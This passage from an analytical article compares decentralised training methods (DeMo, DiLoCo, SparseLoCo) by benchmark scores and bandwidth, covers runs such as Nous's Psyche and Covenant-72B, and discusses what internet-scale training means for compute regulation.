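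Templar, a project that trains models over the internet with anyone who wants to take part, found less benefit from the DCT. Its paper *CCLoco* reports that the DCT helped a great deal when workers picked the largest values from a whole matrix, but much less when they first cut the matrix into blocks. In Templar's own method, which combines compression with 15 local steps between messages, the DCT made the model worse. Templar was promoting a competitor to DeMo and testing under different conditions, so these findings do not overturn the DeMo results. But cutting the matrices into blocks may matter more than using the DCT.

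### How good are the models?

The main DeMo experiments used models of 320 million and 1.18 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens with 64 H100s. These are the results for the larger model, with benchmark scores as fractions of questions answered correctly:

| Method | HellaSwag (completing everyday scenes) | ARC-Easy (school science) | PIQA (physical common sense) | Sent per GPU at each step |
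|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 2,416.6 MB |
| DeMo, *k* = 32 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 110.3 MB |
| DeMo, *k* = 8 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 27.6 MB |
| DeMo, *k* = 2 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 6.9 MB |
| DeMo, *k* = 1 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 3.4 MB |

Only the most extreme setting scored below AdamW, and only on HellaSwag. With *k* = 8, the smaller model also matched or beat AdamW on all three benchmarks while sending 85 times less data. At both sizes, *k* = 2 was enough to reach a lower training loss than AdamW.

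With *k* = 32, a worker keeps one coefficient in 128, but its message is only 22 times smaller than the gradient. This is because each coefficient takes up about 12 bytes, based on the traffic figures, compared with 2 bytes for each number in the gradient. The worker has to send each coefficient's position in the block as well as its value. The 12 bytes may be an 8-byte position and a 4-byte value, which are common defaults in PyTorch, the software library that DeMo uses. If so, the messages could be made much smaller, because 12 bits are enough to identify one of 4,096 positions.

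A more serious problem is that the AdamW baseline was not tuned for the main experiments. Tuning it over the full 100 billion tokens would have taken too much compute, so Peng and colleagues took the learning rates recommended by OLMo, the open-source project whose training code they used. In a smaller test, with a 300-million-parameter model and 20 tokens per parameter, they tried eight learning rates and five values of another AdamW setting, and AdamW beat DeMo after the same number of updates. DeMo's lead in the main experiments may therefore be due in large part to AdamW not being well tuned, and the same could be true of the DisTrO test. DeMo probably produces a somewhat worse model than well-tuned AdamW in the same number of steps, which a developer would accept in return for much less network traffic.

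That thorough search first appeared in the 2026 revision, which also added comparisons with DiLoCo and PowerSGD. PowerSGD is an older compression method that approximates each gradient by the product of two thin matrices. It compressed the gradients about 26-fold and performed slightly worse than DeMo.

The revision also includes a convergence proof, but it gives little evidence that real training runs will converge. The proof assumes a momentum setting that shrinks towards zero as training gets longer, while the experiments used 0.999. Its final bound contains a term that grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.5 and shrinks only with the square root of the number of workers. For a model with a billion parameters, this term makes the bound far weaker than the limit on gradient size that the proof already assumes.

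### Downloads grow with every worker

Because DeMo relies on an all-gather, its saving in downloads shrinks as workers join. If each message is *c* times smaller than a gradient of size *S*, the saving compared with a ring all-reduce among *N* workers is

$$\frac{2\,\frac{N-1}{N}\,S}{(N-1)\,\frac{S}{c}} = \frac{2c}{N}$$

For the DisTrO test, with *c* = 857 and *N* = 32, this gives the factor of 54. Applying the same formula to the 1.18-billion-parameter DeMo model gives the following downloads per worker at each step:

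| Workers | Ring all-reduce | DeMo, *k* = 32 | DeMo, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.2 GB | 0.8 GB | 0.05 GB |
| 64 | 4.8 GB | 7.0 GB | 0.4 GB |
| 1,000 | 4.8 GB | 110 GB | 6.9 GB |

With 64 workers, the number of GPUs in the experiments, *k* = 32 would require a larger download than conventional training. With 1,000 workers, even *k* = 2 would require a larger download.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe DeMo as mainly a method for connecting a small number of data centres. Each centre would use conventional training internally and act as one large worker. Douillard's team had much the same use in mind for DiLoCo, which is very different from training on the home computers of a thousand volunteers.

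A central server could keep each worker's download from growing with the number of workers. In one version of the algorithm in the DeMo paper, a server adds up the messages and sends back only the sign of each parameter's update. Each worker then downloads one bit per parameter, or about 150 MB for this model. This would still take 12 seconds per step on a 100 Mbit/s home connection. The server would have to send 150 GB per step to supply 1,000 workers, and whoever ran it would have the kind of control over training that Nous wanted to avoid.

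### Nous's runs over the internet

In December 2024 Nous Research used DisTrO to train a 15-billion-parameter model over the internet. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says that Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster supplied the computing power, so this was a collaboration between professional data centres. The run passed 11,000 steps, new machines joined along the way, and individual machine failures did not disrupt it. But the announcement gives no final loss, benchmark score or comparison with a conventionally trained model, so it is evidence that the system can keep running, but not that it produces good models. The announcement also claims, without supporting data, that DisTrO compresses traffic by 1,000 to 10,000 times at every step.

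Nous built a network called Psyche for later runs. A program on the Solana blockchain keeps the list of participants and provides the random numbers that determine who trains on which text, while the participants send their DisTrO messages directly to each other. Training is divided into stretches of, for example, 500 steps, and newcomers download the current model and join between stretches. If a participant disappears, the others train on the text assigned to that participant.

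Psyche makes two changes to DeMo. Workers start the next step while messages from the previous one are still in transit, much as in Streaming DiLoCo. They also send only the sign and position of each DCT coefficient. Nous Research says that this makes messages more than three times smaller and that the discarded magnitudes contain almost no useful information. It gives no loss figures to support this. The positions must already be tightly packed for the saving to be that large, since dropping the 4-byte value from a 12-byte entry would make it only a third smaller.

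Nous says that DisTrO messages grow more slowly than the model does, so it also expects communication to become easier to hide as models grow. The DeMo experiments do not support the claim about message size. At the same *k*, the larger model had 3.7 times as many parameters as the smaller one, and its messages were also 3.7 times as large. Messages would grow more slowly than the model only if larger models could still be trained well with a smaller *k* or larger blocks.

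Opening the network to strangers also creates the risk that a participant will send false results. Someone else can repeat the work to check it, but honest results also differ slightly, because chips round numbers differently and, according to Nous, the participants' copies of the model are not exactly identical. The check therefore has to accept small differences without letting an attacker use them to steer the model gradually. Nous described practical verification as an open problem and planned to screen the suppliers of computing power on its test network.

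The first model planned for Psyche was Consilience, with 40 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it would take about 80 times as much computing as INTELLECT-1. Nous presented it as the largest pre-training run over the internet to date, but the article describes a plan, without results. The company chose the size so that a single server with data-centre GPUs could train the model and a gaming card could run it. Owners of gaming cards would therefore have little part in pre-training. Nous expected them to be more useful in reinforcement learning, where much of the work is running the model to generate attempts at a task.

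Templar used DeMo to train its first model with open participation, which had 1 billion parameters. It reported that exchanging even the compressed messages often took as long as the computing, and it turned to DiLoCo's local steps to exchange them less often.

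## Direct comparisons and what they mean for the open internet

Three research teams have tested DiLoCo and DeMo against each other, and their results conflict. Peng and colleagues added a comparison to the 2026 revision of their DeMo paper, and DeMo performed better. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiLoCo performed better. That paper promotes a third method, SparseLoCo, and Sarfi works at Covenant AI, the company behind Templar. The third test is in *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), a University of Southern Denmark paper that extends DeMo to models too large for one GPU.

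| Test | Parameters | Workers | Ranking by loss, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 320 million | 8 | AdamW, DeMo, DiLoCo |
| Sarfi and colleagues | 512 million | 8 | AdamW, DiLoCo, DeMo |
| From and colleagues | 1 billion | 2 | DeMo, AdamW, DiLoCo |

AdamW here means conventional data-parallel training. The first two teams tuned it carefully, and both found that it beats the two alternatives at 20 tokens per parameter. They disagree only about which alternative comes second.

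### Why the tests disagree

Peng and colleagues plotted perplexity against the reduction in the data that each worker receives. At similar reductions, DeMo had lower perplexity than DiLoCo. But they counted coefficients instead of bytes. With *k* = 32, counting coefficients gives a 128-fold reduction in uploads and, with eight workers, a 16-fold reduction in downloads. In their own traffic figures, which include the coefficients' positions, messages are only 21 times smaller than the gradient (29.9 MB against 636.9 MB). By the formula 2*c*/*N*, downloads then fall only about fivefold. The plot therefore compares DeMo with DiLoCo at an *H* of about 16. With the same traffic as DeMo, DiLoCo could use an *H* of about 5, which would probably produce a better model.

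Packing each coefficient into fewer bits could reverse this. The message sizes in the SparseLoCo paper imply 20 bits per DeMo coefficient, 12 for the position and 8 for the value. In that format, DeMo's downloads would fall about 26-fold, and the plot would understate its savings.

In the DeMo paper's DiLoCo run, *H* = 10, so workers synchronise far more often than in most DiLoCo experiments. DiLoCo should do well at that setting, so DeMo's lower loss is evidence in favour of DeMo, unless the team tuned DiLoCo poorly. They report trying five outer learning rates but don't report a search over the inner AdamW's learning rate.

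Sarfi and colleagues tested DiLoCo under more favorable conditions than DeMo. They tried up to 20 combinations of settings for DiLoCo and six for DeMo. They do not list the subtraction setting *α* among the settings they searched, so they may have used DeMo's original value of 1 instead of the better 0.2. They also consider DeMo's lack of an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW a disadvantage.

The Danish test by From and colleagues put DiLoCo at a disadvantage because they ran every low-communication method on DeMo's optimizer. What they call DiLoCo is only its schedule of synchronising every few steps. In a side experiment, their version of AdamW beat DeMo's optimizer only when combined with that schedule. The main test left out the part DiLoCo needed most, its optimizer, so it is weak evidence about the method DeepMind uses.

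The study is more informative about DeMo. With two machines, all the low-communication methods ran about 2.6 times faster than conventional training. With 64 machines, DeMo came close to AdamW's loss but became much slower, which the team attributes to the all-gather. The team also measured how much traffic sending positions adds. When workers chose entries at random from a shared seed, they could work out the positions themselves, and traffic fell from 291 to 152 Mbit/s. Random choice beat DeMo at translation but did worse on language modelling and image classification.

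### The same run on a home connection

We can use the message sizes in the SparseLoCo paper to estimate how well each method would suit a volunteer who uploads at 60 Mbit/s. Each run trained the 512-million-parameter model on about 10 billion tokens in 2,445 steps. The upload times below assume that each worker sends one copy of each message to a server, which returns one average for AdamW and DiLoCo or forwards the seven other workers' messages for DeMo and SparseLoCo.

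| Method | Loss | Uploads | Time per upload | Total upload time | Total download |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.69 | 2,445 | 136 s | 92 hours | 2,494 GB |
| DiLoCo, *H* = 15 | 2.76 | 163 | 68 s | 3.1 hours | 84 GB |
| DeMo, *k* = 32 | 2.83 | 2,445 | 1.3 s | 54 minutes | 171 GB |
| DeMo, *k* = 128 | 2.86 | 2,445 | 5.3 s | 3.6 hours | 685 GB |
| SparseLoCo, *H* = 15, *k* = 32 | 2.79 | 163 | 0.7 s | 2 minutes | 6 GB |
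| SparseLoCo, *H* = 15, *k* = 128 | 2.70 | 163 | 2.3 s | 6 minutes | 20 GB |

The sparser DeMo run needs less than a third of DiLoCo's upload time but twice its download time. With only eight workers, having the server send back one sign per parameter wouldn't reduce downloads much, from 70 MB per step to 64 MB. Without a server, DeMo would also take longer than DiLoCo to upload. Each worker would have to send or forward seven messages per step, which would take 6.3 hours in total, while DiLoCo would take 5.4 hours with a ring all-reduce.

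DiLoCo can also match DeMo's upload time by synchronising less often. At *H* = 50, it would need 49 bursts, or about 56 minutes. Sarfi and colleagues measured a loss of 2.81 at that setting, compared with 2.83 for DeMo. Trying a few more settings for DeMo might have closed this gap, but DeMo's downloads would still be about seven times larger than DiLoCo's.

### What counts as a consumer connection

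In the DisTrO report, Peng and colleagues promised "no-compromise pre-training" over consumer connections, assuming upload speeds of only 10 Mbit/s. Willison (2024) wrote that if DisTrO worked as advertised, thousands of home users could lend their GPUs to a single project. Douillard has called 400 Mbit/s "consumer-grade bandwidth", though that is nearly seven times the typical upload speed. Some homes have connections that fast, but a method that needs one would exclude most volunteers.

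The two sides also disagree about amortisation, which here means sending one large message after many training steps. Douillard presents this as the point of DiLoCo, while the DisTrO report counts avoiding it as an advantage and lists DiLoCo among earlier "ad-hoc low-communication optimizers". The revised DeMo paper, by the Nous team and its co-authors, acknowledges DiLoCo's success in practice but adds that infrequent synchronisation can make training less predictable. The two teams do not appear to have debated each other directly in public.

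### SparseLoCo combines the two methods

A SparseLoCo worker takes *H* AdamW steps alone and computes its outer gradient, as in DiLoCo. It then sends only the largest entries in each block of 64 by 64 numbers and keeps the rest for later, as in DeMo but without the DCT:

$$e_i \leftarrow \beta e_i + \Delta_i \qquad \hat\Delta_i = Q\big(\text{top-}k(e_i)\big) \qquad e_i \leftarrow e_i - \hat\Delta_i \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat\Delta_i$$

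The buffer $e_i$ holds what worker *i* has not yet sent, *β* is 0.95, and *Q* rounds each chosen entry to 2 bits. The final step has no outer momentum, and this omission is essential.

Like Douillard's team before them, Sarfi and colleagues found that ordinary DiLoCo performs badly with top-*k* sparsification. Adding sparsification and error feedback raised the loss of a 178-million-parameter model from 2.97 to 3.30. They suspect that outer momentum keeps pushing the model toward the few large entries that workers send. SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.91 at the same level of sparsification.

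The buffer seems to replace the outer momentum, since it also accumulates past outer gradients. Removing the outer momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss of the 512-million-parameter model from 2.760 to 2.868. The team then gave each worker its own momentum and deleted the largest 25% of the momentum's entries after every synchronisation, much as error feedback would. The loss was 2.761, almost the same as for ordinary DiLoCo. This may also explain why DeMo did worse with *k* = 128 than with *k* = 32, since a worker that sends too much keeps too little in its buffer to act as momentum.

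SparseLoCo's best loss, 2.70, is only 0.01 above AdamW's, with about 890 times less data to upload, but reaching it requires frequent synchronisation. At *H* = 50, its best loss was 2.78 with eight workers and 2.88 with 32, compared with 2.81 and 2.93 for DiLoCo. Using more workers therefore still raises the loss, at least for small models. With 2 billion parameters and 16 workers, SparseLoCo came within 0.02 of AdamW. The SparseLoCo team searched up to 60 combinations of settings for its own method, three times as many as for DiLoCo, so SparseLoCo's lead may be somewhat exaggerated.

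### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the largest collaborative run of its kind. Up to 20 participants contributed to each update, with *H* = 30. Anyone could join without approval, and at least 70 participants did so during the run. But the project expected each of them to have at least eight B200s, data-centre GPUs a generation newer than the H100.

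The project also had to guard against false results, a problem that Nous had left open. A validator measures whether a participant's update lowers the loss on small samples of text. If the update helps more with random text than with the text assigned to that participant, this suggests copying, and the participant gets a negative score. Participants exchange messages through Cloudflare, a commercial storage service.

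Lidin and colleagues report that participants computed for 20 minutes and communicated for 70 seconds, over connections that never exceeded 500 Mbit/s down and 110 Mbit/s up. These figures are inconsistent. The stated compression ratio of 146 implies messages of about 2 GB, and each of the 20 participants has to download 19 of them, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. A 70-second download would need more than 4 Gbit/s, so the team may have meant megabytes per second instead of megabits. If so, the run is good evidence that training works between professional data centres, but not that it works over home connections.

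Compression alone was not enough. Each step took about 40 seconds of computing, and exchanging messages of this size after every one, as in DeMo, would have required 70 seconds of communication per step.

The paper also compares the model with earlier internet-trained models and with two conventional models of similar size:

| Model | Method | Parameters | Tokens | ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | HellaSwag | MMLU |
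|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | DiLoCo | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Consilience | DeMo | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | SparseLoCo | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | Conventional | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | Conventional | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |

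Covenant-72B is roughly level with the two conventional models, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and the models were trained on different data. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU may come from a short final phase of training on instructions, code, mathematics and other selected text. The SparseLoCo paper lists an MMLU score of 61.1 for the model, lower than both conventional models, but that score is probably from before the final phase.

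Consilience did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven benchmarks in the paper, despite having four times as many parameters. This isn't a fair test of DeMo, because Nous had trained this version of Consilience on only 1.2 trillion of a planned 20 trillion tokens. Models also usually improve markedly when developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and Consilience had probably not reached that stage.

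### Rules that depend on large data centres

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about 1,000 times fewer than the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, had used. Internet runs had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up around mid-2031.

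Covenant-72B did not narrow the gap. Training it took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations by the usual estimate, within the range Epoch AI had already given. In July 2026, Sarfi and colleagues still described it as the largest deployment of its kind. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced a run nearly six times larger than the top of Epoch AI's range by then. Growth may have slowed, though a single run can't establish a trend.

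Training over the open internet is still far from matching the hardware of a large data centre. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update, which means about 135 B200 GPUs if each had eight. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, roughly a thousand times more if a B200 counts as two or three H100s.

Epoch AI expects the supply of chips to limit internet training more than bandwidth does. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power for a 100-day training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The infrastructure behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for 3 × 10²⁷ operations. From this, Epoch AI concludes that networks for training over the internet could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably won't catch up with the frontier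 this decade.

In issue 418 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calls distributed training a "political technology" because it could increase the number of organisations able to train frontier models. He suspects that centralised training will always be better, but thinks the gap is closing. His example is DiLoCoX, a variant of DiLoCo that a Chinese team tested on a 107-billion-parameter model over simulated 1 Gbit/s links. The gap was still large in that test, with a loss of 4.20 compared with 3.90 for conventional training, which means 35% higher perplexity.

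Internet training affects regulators even before it reaches the frontier. Rules that apply only to large data centres already do not cover models such as Covenant-72B. As chips and algorithms improve, developers will be able to train more capable models with the same number of scattered machines. Epoch AI therefore sees decentralised training as a limit on such rules even if it never catches up with the frontier.

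The choice between DiLoCo and DeMo barely affects this conclusion. Neither method provides more chips, and both require every worker to hold the whole model, which keeps most home computers out of large runs. Either would also be difficult to detect from traffic volume. For example, a Covenant-72B participant uploaded about 2 GB every 21 minutes, an average of only 12 Mbit/s.

A more immediate problem for regulators is that a company could divide a large run among several data centres, each too small to attract attention. There is better evidence that DiLoCo would work for this, because DeepMind has published tests of it between distant sites. But with so few workers, DeMo's downloads would also be manageable. A rule could cover both methods by counting all the computing used to train a model, wherever it takes place. To enforce it, regulators would need to know who controls the chips and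 what those chips are training, as well as where the largest data centres are.
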